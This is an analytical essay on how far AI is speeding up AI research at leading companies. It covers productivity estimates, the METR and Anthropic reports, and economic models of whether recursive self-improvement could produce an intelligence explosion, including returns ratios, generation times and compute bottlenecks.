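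Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticised the cuts.

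The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Only the private version gave the central estimate, which was just below two times, and said that the true figure might plausibly be above it, although Anthropic thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the danger of a catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

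### Why people can feel twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji reactions, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average in October. A few months earlier, their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was half that. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little thought into their answers.

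Most people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) cited this gap of 40 percentage points when it published a later survey of AI users. When METR tried to repeat the trial, it lost participants who did not want to work without AI. It also could not reliably measure how long each task took people who ran several AI agents at once (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

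Careful estimates have been much lower than the polls. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before the announcement of Claude Mythos in the spring, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of 1.4 at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 a few months later. Anthropic's surveys are weaker evidence. METR (2026) criticised the company's February risk report for relying on a survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

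But even if the figure of 12 were accurate for some kinds of work, the company would not improve its models 12 times as fast. Suppose a research project takes 20 days, ten for programming and ten for choosing the idea, interpreting the results and discussing them with colleagues. If AI makes the programming 12 times as fast, it takes 0.8 days instead of ten. The whole project then takes 10.8 days, so the researcher finishes it 1.85 times as fast. Even if the programming took no time, the project would still take ten days, and the speed-up would be only 2.

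In practice the researcher will not do the same project in the same way. Once code is cheap, it makes sense to run experiments that used to be too much trouble, and some of these will pay off. The fixed project therefore understates the benefit. A formula that economists call Cobb-Douglas allows for this by letting more of one kind of work partly make up for a shortage of another:

researcher's output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

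The exponents are the shares of time researchers spent on each kind of work before AI. With 12 times as much code and the same amount of other work, output is multiplied by the square root of 12, or about 3.5.

The company's progress also depends on the computers that run the experiments. Greenblatt has suggested that overall research speed might be roughly proportional to researchers' output to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, a 3.5-fold rise in researchers' output speeds up overall research by a factor of 3.5^0.55, or about 2. A twelvefold gain in programming is therefore compatible with METR's estimate for the company. The table shows the same calculation for other gains.

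| Speed-up in programming | Each researcher's output | Company's research as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.5 times |

The close match at 12 is partly luck. If researchers' output counted for 0.3 instead of 0.55, the company would be only 1.5 times as fast, and at 0.8 it would be 2.7 times as fast. The polls also asked people about their work in general, not just programming. If everyone did 12 times as much of everything, the formula would make the company almost four times as fast, which is above METR's range. So employees probably exaggerated, or were thinking mainly of the tasks they use AI for.

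### What eight times as much code implies

The amount of code people add can be measured without relying on their impressions of their own speed. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, analyzed what this implies for research, though he presented the analysis as his own opinion and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

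With the same formula, eight times as much code makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive. The obvious objection is that code might be nearly useless without more of the other work, or might replace it easily, and the formula assumes something in between. Kwa therefore used a more general version, in which a number σ measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. If g is the speed-up in programming, and researchers divide their time in the best way, each one's output rises by a factor of

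U = [0.5 × g^(σ−1) + 0.5]^(1/(σ−1)).

For example, if σ is 2 and programming is 4.8 times as fast, U is half of 4.8 plus half of 1, or 2.9.

| How easily code replaces other work | Programming speed-up behind eight times the code | Share of time now spent programming | Rise in researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not easily (σ = 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
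| Easily (σ = 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The answer depends little on how easily code can replace other work, because researchers would adjust their time. If extra code were of little use on its own, they would program less and work on whatever was holding them back, so they could produce eight times as much code only if programming had become enormously faster. If code could easily replace other work, they would program nearly all day, and a smaller speed-up in programming would be enough to produce that much code.

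This reasoning assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote more lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI (1.83 times as many by the central estimate, although the range was wide). Dividing by 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase in code to a 4.4-fold increase. If AI also helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate of a researcher's gain falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

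People may also write code because it has become easy or fun rather than because the research needs it. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching AI agents at work and a second full analysis of a project just to check one result. One reader of the LessWrong version reported something similar in product development, where AI made it easier to try out ideas but good ones turned up about as often as before.

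Kwa estimated that programming tools alone make each researcher about 2.5 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make the company's research about 1.7 times as fast. METR's later figures imply a similar speedup from AI, 1.7 or 1.8 times, even though they are based on model performance rather than counts of code. The agreement supports both estimates only loosely, because Anthropic's models improved between July and October and AI probably helps with more than programming.

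### Reports from DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of ability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and more investment by the organisation. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of changes to its code.

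AI could be speeding up research even if the index is steady. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow down without extra help, and AI may be supplying just enough to keep the pace the same. But the same argument applies to Anthropic, where progress did speed up. The two companies may use AI differently, and their indexes may not measure the same abilities. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with Anthropic having gained a good deal and some others very little.

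Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, was more enthusiastic in an interview that appeared on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He was using the term in its broad sense, in which AI helps to build its successors but need not work alone. His remark is still hard to reconcile with the October report. AI's effect may have grown quickly that autumn, or he may have been counting help that maintains the usual rate of progress. A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, so DeepMind's October figures deserve more weight until the company publishes new ones.

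In April, when it described Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that AI was still well short of producing a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress, and that most of the gain was in engineering rather than research judgement. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, it said that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. The threshold applies whether the company observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

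Anthropic's statement is consistent with METR's figures. Kwa describes the threshold as a twofold speed-up, and if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone falls slightly short of that threshold. METR's uncertainty range extends well above and below it. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy, thought the company had already crossed it. The statement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic expects a much stronger effect soon, but it does not add a new measurement.

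OpenAI's "High" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra in self-improvement describes what the model can do, not how much faster the company works. If the model is like a capable mid-career engineer assisting every researcher, it might double each researcher's output. By Greenblatt's formula, the company would then work about 1.5 times as fast with the same computers. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028, so it does not consider its current models to be AI researchers.

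### What became of Hall's predictions

Hall inferred that programming was hard for AI from the lack of drastically better programming assistants in 2009. This was a good argument for about 15 years. Even in the first half of 2025, AI slowed down the experienced programmers in METR's trial. A year later, Anthropic's contributors were producing eight times as much code as before. Hall was right that programmers would adopt such assistants quickly, but now that the assistants exist, his argument suggests that programming is not so hard for AI.

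He also expected the first human-level AIs to do the work of secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. AI systems learned to program before they could do most office jobs reliably, and people still drive nearly all trucks. Programming suits AI because there is a huge amount of code to learn from and a computer can often check immediately whether a program works. Today's AI is not broadly human-level, so the prediction can't be tested yet. But Hall used it to explain why AI would be slow to start contributing to its own improvement, and AI has begun to contribute before reaching human level.

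This speedup mainly weakens the rate version of Hall's objection, which counts one AI as one extra researcher among 30,000. If METR's guess is right, AI now adds about 80% to the pace of a leading company, even though it is still worse than people at much of the job. It can do this because every researcher uses many copies of it for the parts of the work it does best. Hall's calculation is still correct for one copy doing one person's work, but companies do not use AI that way.

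The evidence weakens the threshold version much less. Hall also doubted a hard takeoff because the hardest part of programming is working out the overall design. That fits well with Anthropic's April account of where AI helped and with METR's finding that AI could not make the most important contributions to training by itself. Far better tools can greatly speed up research that would still stop if the human researchers left. The speed-up at Anthropic does not settle the separate question of whether AI must be superhuman before they can leave. It also does not affect the logical version, because measuring progress cannot refute a charge of circular reasoning.

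### How to measure progress without people

Anthropic lists several stages in how AI came to help build AI. Employees first wrote everything themselves, then copied short pieces of code from chatbots, then let agents edit whole files. Agents now run code and hand hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, "closing the loop", AI would build and train new models itself, but Anthropic gives no date for this.

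Most of the usual measures could reach their maximum without showing that this stage had begun. For example, AI could write all of a company's code while people made every decision about what the code should do. The share of changes that need no human is a better measure, but the easy changes are automated first. At DeepMind, the 12% that needed no human could be mostly small repairs, and the other 88% might include all the important decisions. AI could even speed up research tenfold and still depend completely on people.

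A direct measurement would compare what AI achieves alone with what people and AI achieve together. A company could give two groups the same starting model, data and computing power for long enough to train a better model. In one group, researchers would work with AI as usual. In the other, AI would choose and run the experiments, judge the results and decide what to train, and people could intervene only to stop it from doing something dangerous. Outsiders would then test both new models on tasks that neither group had seen.

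Suppose the group with people improved its model by ten points and the AI-only group improved its own by two. AI alone would then progress at a fifth of the joint pace, and the company could repeat the comparison with each new generation. The loop would be running without people once the AI-only group could keep making progress from one model to the next, even if it was slower than the group with researchers. People would no longer make a difference once both groups improved equally fast.

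The comparison would have to count any hidden help people gave the AI group, such as writing its tests, cleaning its data or choosing its goal in advance. A company could begin by giving the AI group a single stage of training, such as selecting the data, and leave the rest to people. That would cost far less than training a complete model, and it would be better evidence about the loop than another poll of the staff.

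## Whether each improvement makes the next one come faster

Even if AI can carry on AI research without people, the research may slow down. Better software speeds up the work by letting a company run more AI researchers on the same computers, but the easiest improvements tend to be found first, so later ones are harder to find. Progress accelerates only if the speedup outweighs this added difficulty, no matter how capable the system that started the process was.

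### The standard model

Most recent models of this loop adapt an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* derives the AI version in three steps:

1. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that if A doubles, the same computers can do twice as much AI work of the same quality. A grows at a rate proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the amount of research labour.
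2. Once AI does all the research, L equals compute times A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.
3. If compute stays fixed, L rises in step with A, so A grows at a rate proportional to A^(1+λ−β).

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. In practice, some researchers try the same ideas or get in one another's way. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 2^0.6 ≈ 1.52 times as fast.

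The other exponent, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With β = 0.4, each doubling of A reduces the percentage growth that a fixed number of researchers can achieve to 2^−0.4 = 0.76 of what it was.

With these values, one doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace by 1.52 because there are more researchers and by 0.76 because ideas are harder to find. Together, these effects make software improve 15% faster, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. In general, each doubling multiplies the pace by 2^(λ−β), so progress speeds up whenever λ is larger than β.

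In other words, the returns ratio, r = λ/β, must be above 1. This ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. It plays much the same role here as the proportionality thesis does in Chalmers's induction.

Forethought's paper uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which can be confused with the ratio λ/β. In the example above, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, but their sizes are not comparable.

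Hall's example of 30,000 copies is the special case λ = β, because he held the pace of software progress constant. If progress were proportional to the workforce, λ would be 1 and β would be 0.

### Why acceleration can still be slow

Suppose that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| λ | β | r | Length of the tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
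|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 42 months | 242 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.4 months | 70 months |
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 2.5 days | 28 months |

When r is 1.5, progress accelerates from the beginning, but the ten doublings still take 70 months. When r is 5, they take 28 months, and the first two account for 19 of those. In this model, an explosion requires r above 1, but that doesn't make it sudden. The speed also doesn't depend on r alone. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.2, r would still be 1.5, but the ten doublings would take 90 months instead of 70.

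The starting pace matters just as much. If handing the research over to AI cut the first doubling to one month, all the times in the table would shrink to a twelfth, and the totals would be about 20, 10, 6 and 2 months. A company could then make its software a thousand times as efficient in under two years, even with r at 0.67. Forethought points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, it would produce a decade of progress every year even without further acceleration.

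These results make Yudkowsky's choice between a stall and an explosion look too stark. If r is near 1, progress may speed up or slow down gradually for a long time. With r at 1.5, however, all the doublings after the tenth would fit into another 23 months, and efficiency would then be infinite. Forethought doubts that anyone in the field expects this, because some limit on software or hardware would stop the process first. The model can still describe the years before that limit well.

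### Estimates from past progress

Researchers can estimate r from past data without estimating λ and β separately. If progress has been steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if companies have to triple their research effort every year to keep software efficiency tripling every year, the extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and r is 1.

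Eth and Davidson (2025) took this approach in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for Forethought, comparing software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growing number of researchers. In a 2024 survey for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho had reviewed ways of making such estimates.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that both studies found progress slows if research effort stays fixed. This means β is above 0, so ideas get harder to find. But r could still be 1 or higher, because AI labour would grow along with efficiency.

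Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, assuming that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. But the estimates of software progress the researchers collected vary widely, and so do the resulting values of r.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | r if effort triples each year | r if effort doubles each year |
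|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Basic training of small models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 times | Basic training of the largest models | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 times | Basic training | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The column for tripled effort is probably closer to the truth, since companies spend more on computers than on staff and their computing power has grown faster than their staff. Even so, the estimates range from a loop that fades to one that accelerates strongly. Most of them also measure the cost of training a model, whereas the number of AIs that can work as researchers depends on the cost of running one, and the two costs may fall at different rates.

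The newest estimate, from Tadepalli (2026), is also close to the dividing line. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models two ways AI can get better. It can become able to do a larger share of research tasks, or do more work per unit of compute on the tasks it already handles. In the model, acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other.

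Tadepalli estimates that the share of tasks is probably growing fast enough, while efficiency is "on the knife-edge". He ran simulations with the uncertain values drawn at random, and 49% of them produced an explosion. This makes an explosion a serious possibility on the basis of ordinary past trends.

### The sceptical case

A feedback loop can exist without producing runaway growth. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets. It pays $5 million for research that makes production 3% more efficient, which saves $300,000 a year. The savings can pay for more research, but the company needs more than 16 years to recover the cost of the first round. Similarly, better teachers train better teachers, but the quality of teaching doesn't grow explosively.

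David Thorstad made a general version of this case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argued that good ideas become harder to find and that a shortage of one input can hold back the rest. He also pointed out that huge increases in computing power had brought only roughly linear gains in abilities such as chess.

His point about ideas is well supported. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that steady progress has required ever more effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. But in a newer study of American companies, described in EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, Teresa Fort and others question whether ideas are getting harder to find in the economy as a whole. Their study contains little about AI in particular.

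The point about chess is weaker because it depends on the scale used to measure playing strength. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so, as Forethought notes, the same history of progress is linear in rating points and exponential in a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the one before. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

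Advocates can accept all of this except the last step. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) observes that improvements can take more and more work while arriving faster. For example, suppose the AI workforce doubles each time efficiency doubles. The next doubling then takes 25% less time than the last if it requires 50% more work, but 25% more time if it requires 150% more work. The increasing work therefore counts against an explosion only if it grows faster than the AI workforce.

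Higher costs also matter less if better AI pays for them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add two effects that the simple model leaves out: progress in one field of research can help another, and higher economic output can pay for more research. Growth could then become explosive even if software research alone could not sustain it. Cunningham and colleagues expect feedback loops through the wider economy to be slower, so these loops support the case for a soft takeoff more than for a hard one.

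Naam doubts that large numbers of AI researchers would help as much as most models assume. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he reviews experiments in which many agents work in parallel. More agents solve many problems sooner, but they solve few problems that a smaller group couldn't, and the gains on hard problems shrink very quickly as agents are added. If research works the same way, λ is small. With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.4, r would be only 0.25.

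These experiments are a good warning against simply multiplying copies, though they may understate λ. A group working on one problem soon runs out of useful ways to divide it, but a research company can give its agents thousands of different questions. It can also use more efficient software to run each copy faster, which should duplicate less work than running more copies.

### Naam's estimate and the later measurements

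Naam's best-known figure, from 27 September 2026, is that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the strength is the product of three quantities and must exceed 1 for the loop to sustain itself. The quantities are how much more research a company gets done when its AI becomes more capable, how much more capable AI becomes when software becomes more efficient, and r. On this scale, Naam's figure corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2.

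Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In past data, a doubling of software efficiency corresponded to a gain of about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if research effort also doubles over those 4.5 points, which is roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

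The actual gain was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later said AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, so the loop was just over half as strong as it needed to be.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so an average over the whole period may be lower than the latest value. In a METR research note, two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

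METR estimated in November that AI alone made progress at Anthropic about 1.8 times as fast. This estimate allows a better check because it did not rely only on staff's self-reports. The table shows the same calculation for this and earlier figures. Nobody has published the number of index points over which the 1.8-fold gain built up, so the last three rows use different assumed values.

| Gain from AI | Index points over which it built up | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
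|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 to 2 times (METR's survey of technical workers) | 16 | 2–4% | 3.5 to 7 times |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 16 | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 1.8 times (METR's November estimate) | 25 | 2% | 6.5 times |
| 1.8 times | 16 | 4% | 4 times |
| 1.8 times | 4 | 16% | Almost strong enough already |

Naam's range fits a gain that built up slowly, but it is too pessimistic if most of the gain came with the latest models. There are two reasons to think the loop is somewhat stronger than the table suggests. First, the 1.8 measures the gain in the speed of progress, and total research effort must have risen by more than that if researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ at 0.6, effort would have risen 2.7-fold, and over 16 points the loop would have to be only 2.5 times as strong. Second, software progress must have sped up by more than progress as a whole, because METR found that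 faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

At least for Anthropic, the measurements do contradict another of Naam's claims, that there was no sign of acceleration. According to Zvi, METR also saw no diminishing returns strong enough to stop progress from speeding up further, though its analysis of bottlenecks is not public. However, *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions critics who think Anthropic's gains come from spending on compute that is growing even faster than its models' abilities.

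These critics rightly point out that Anthropic's progress sped up while it was adding chips and staff, whereas a self-sustaining loop would have to keep accelerating without those additions. A twofold acceleration could therefore occur even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Naam was probably right in September 2026 that it was too weak, but perhaps by a smaller margin than he thought.

His figure also applies to research that still depends on people, so it could change abruptly. While people do much of the work, doubling the software's efficiency falls far short of doubling total research effort. If AI did everything, doubling the efficiency would double the research labour, and in the standard model the strength of the loop would equal r. On present estimates, it could then jump from well below 1 to near 1, unless a shortage of compute for experiments held it back. Naam replies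 that diminishing returns would remain even with fully autonomous AI, which is true, but r already accounts for them.

### Efficiency is not intelligence

In the standard model, A measures how much work the software does per unit of compute, and the quality of each AI researcher stays fixed. Forethought therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. Like Hall's 5 billion human equivalents, the result is more research ability of an ordinary kind. The model may understate what would happen, since the AIs could also work on making their successors smarter.

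The model may also overstate what adding more researchers can achieve. Tadepalli points out that it implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. He finds this implausible, so his own model treats the range of tasks AI can do as a separate condition.

The acceleration could also be limited to work that is easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could become superhuman at making training more efficient while its judgement improved slowly in fields where work is harder to check. It might later discover a method that extended the gains to those fields, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, but this doesn't necessarily follow from the researchers' model.

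Even progress in algorithms might come in spurts. If a calculation already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, better code can at most double its speed. AI might quickly improve many such calculations in training, after which progress would slow because most of the remaining computing time goes to parts that AI cannot improve as easily. A value of r measured during the spurt would be misleadingly high.

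Some measures can even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Forethought gives the example of the average time an AI works before it makes a mistake. If the AI stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, this time becomes infinite, but its success rate has only reached 100%, and it might still be unable to do harder tasks. An r well above 1 is thus good evidence that the amount of research AI can do would rise rapidly, but weaker evidence that the rise would end in superintelligence.

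### What data would narrow the range

The rate of efficiency progress is the most valuable thing to measure because it accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion in Tadepalli's model, more than any other factor. Outsiders have only rough estimates of how much compute companies have used to train models since 2024. A company could publish how much compute it needed each year to reach the same level of ability, which would reveal less about its methods than most of what Anthropic removed from METR's report.

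Figures on how companies divide their research spending would also help, because research effort may now be growing much faster than before. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their research spending goes to such work, but suppose it is 5%, and that this work grows at that rate while everything else triples each year. Research effort then grows about 4.5-fold a year, and if software efficiency still only triples, r falls from 1 to 0.73.

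Past trends cannot show what would happen if research labour grew and compute did not, because both have grown together. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* for testing this directly. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, which would be cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

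If r is close to 1, even good data may not show which side of 1 it is on. An estimate of 1.1, plus or minus 0.3, would fit both a fading loop and an accelerating one. The value can also change as AI takes over new kinds of work or uses up the easy improvements, so no measurement over a short period can confirm or rule out an explosion. Repeated estimates over several generations of models would at least show whether r was rising or falling.

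## Whether experiments, chips and training time slow the process

A company has to test an idea, train a model that uses it and put that model to work before the gain in efficiency helps with anything else. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. In the standard model there is no such delay, because progress is treated as continuous and even a tiny gain speeds up research at once. If the generation time is three months, repeated self-improvement cannot turn a human-level AI into a superintelligence overnight, even with a very high returns ratio.

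### Fast growth without a vertical rise

Suppose each round takes six months and adds the square of the AI's current ability. If ability starts at 1, it grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after two and a half years. This is faster than exponential growth, because each round multiplies ability by more than the round before. But ability is finite on every date, because only a finite number of rounds have finished by then and each one added a finite amount.

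The continuous version of the same rule is dA/dn = A², where n counts rounds. In this version, A reaches infinity after one round, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2. The continuous equation lets gains from the first week speed up the second week, but a company has to wait for a training run to finish before it can use the gains.

A vertical rise, in which ability passes every finite level before some fixed date, therefore requires shorter and shorter rounds. Ord proves that it happens only under two conditions:

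1. The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who wrote paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
2. Ability eventually passes every finite level, which he calls boundlessness.

Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4 and so on meet the Zeno condition because they add up to two years. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also get shorter, but their total length grows without limit, so only finitely many finish by any given date (about 12,000 in the first ten years). If the rounds do shrink fast enough, the total gain can grow without limit in a finite time even when each round adds little, such as 1 per round or 1/n in the nth round.

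Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other, but a variation on Ord's own example shows that this failure may matter little in practice. An AI starts with an ability of 1, its rounds last 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, and each round multiplies its ability A by 2^A. After four rounds, or just over two years, its ability is a number with 620 digits, yet that ability never rises vertically. A second AI takes 1/n^1.01 years over its nth round and gains 1/n in ability. It meets both conditions, but its vertical rise comes after about a century, and its ability is still below 12 after ten years. So ruling out a vertical rise does not rule out a hard takeoff, which depends on how short the rounds become and how much each one adds.

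### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff, the mathematician who described the ideal method of prediction, had already used shrinking rounds in 1985, and Ord retells his example. It works like the argument that Hutter quoted from Yudkowsky. AIs take over the research that makes computers faster, and each doubling of computing speed then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the total is

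2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that computers do not have to improve exponentially for this to work. Infinitely many generations still fit into a finite time if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

In practice, doubling times stop shrinking for several reasons. Keeping up Moore's law has taken more and more researchers and money, and chips have physical limits. A factory also takes time to make a new kind of chip, however fast its designers think. The table shows Solomonoff's example with a minimum doubling time.

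| Shortest possible doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| No limit | 4 years |
| 3 months | 5 years and 3 months |
| 1 year | 11 years |

A minimum of three months per doubling removes the vertical rise but delays the thousandfold gain by little more than a year. After the first four doublings, speed increases 16-fold every year. A minimum of one year per doubling has a much larger effect.

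Ord thinks an intelligence explosion would probably go through phases like these. At first, progress is exponential, at the pace of human researchers. It then speeds up as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, it levels off as the AI approaches a limit on its ability. In this account, the explosion Yudkowsky describes is the second phase, which ends when machines rather than people set the pace.

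### From chip factories to scaffolds

AI can help to improve AI in several ways, and their generation times range from decades to seconds.

| What AI improves | Time to go round once |
|---|---|
| The technology for making chips, such as a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet light that prints today's finest circuits | Decades |
| The number of chip factories | Years |
| The design of chips for existing factories | Longer than the design work alone, because a factory still has to make the chips and a data centre has to install them |
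| The basic training of a large model | Months |
| A model's behaviour and skills, by further training (fine-tuning) | About half an hour for the small models in the automated safety research at Anthropic, and longer for large ones |
| The scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions | Seconds |

Ord gives figures for improvement loops in chipmaking technology, basic training and scaffolds. A takeoff in days would have to rely on the fast loops, which could complete thousands of rounds in the time the slow ones take to complete one. If each round took an hour, an AI would need to become only about 4% more efficient per round to be a thousand times as efficient after a week.

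Such small gains would have to continue for 168 rounds, but the fast loops change only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold soon has the best scaffold for its model, and Ord thinks it is very unlikely to take off without changes to the model itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine had the same limitation because it could not retrain its language model. Fine-tuning can go further because it changes the model. But the largest gains in ability have come with new models, so the months it takes to train one are probably the most important limit.

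Training could also become quicker. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems in which each generation speeds up the training of the next. If software becomes ten times as efficient, a company can repeat a 90-day training run in nine days on the same chips. If it becomes a hundred times as efficient, the run takes less than a day. However, the shorter run only reproduces the old model. A company that wants a better one may have to use much of the gain for more training, so it has to choose between shorter runs and larger improvements.

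Anthropic's three unreleased models came roughly six weeks apart, but its generation time could be much longer, because training runs can overlap and a new model helps only with work that starts after it is ready. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for basic training and the later stage where models practise on tasks with checkable answers. The reports would show whether generation times are getting shorter, which the usual benchmark scores do not measure.

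### When more researchers wait for machines

AI researchers also have to try out their ideas, and some ideas need large experiments. Suppose a company has 100 promising ideas a month and enough computers to test all of them. With 100 times as many AI researchers, it has 10,000 ideas, but it can still test only 100. The extra researchers help only if they choose better ideas or find ways to test them with less computing power. They may even reduce the number of experiments, because they run on chips that could be used for testing.

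Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ, the same number that Kwa used for code and other research work. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per employee, σ is 2. With L for research labour and K for the compute used in experiments, both relative to their starting amounts and equally important at the start, total research effort is

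F = [0.5 × K^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.5 × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The table shows how much research effort increases when labour grows and compute stays the same.

| How easily labour replaces compute | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | No change | No change | No change |
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
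| Easily (σ = 2) | 4.3 times | 30 times | 2,550 times |

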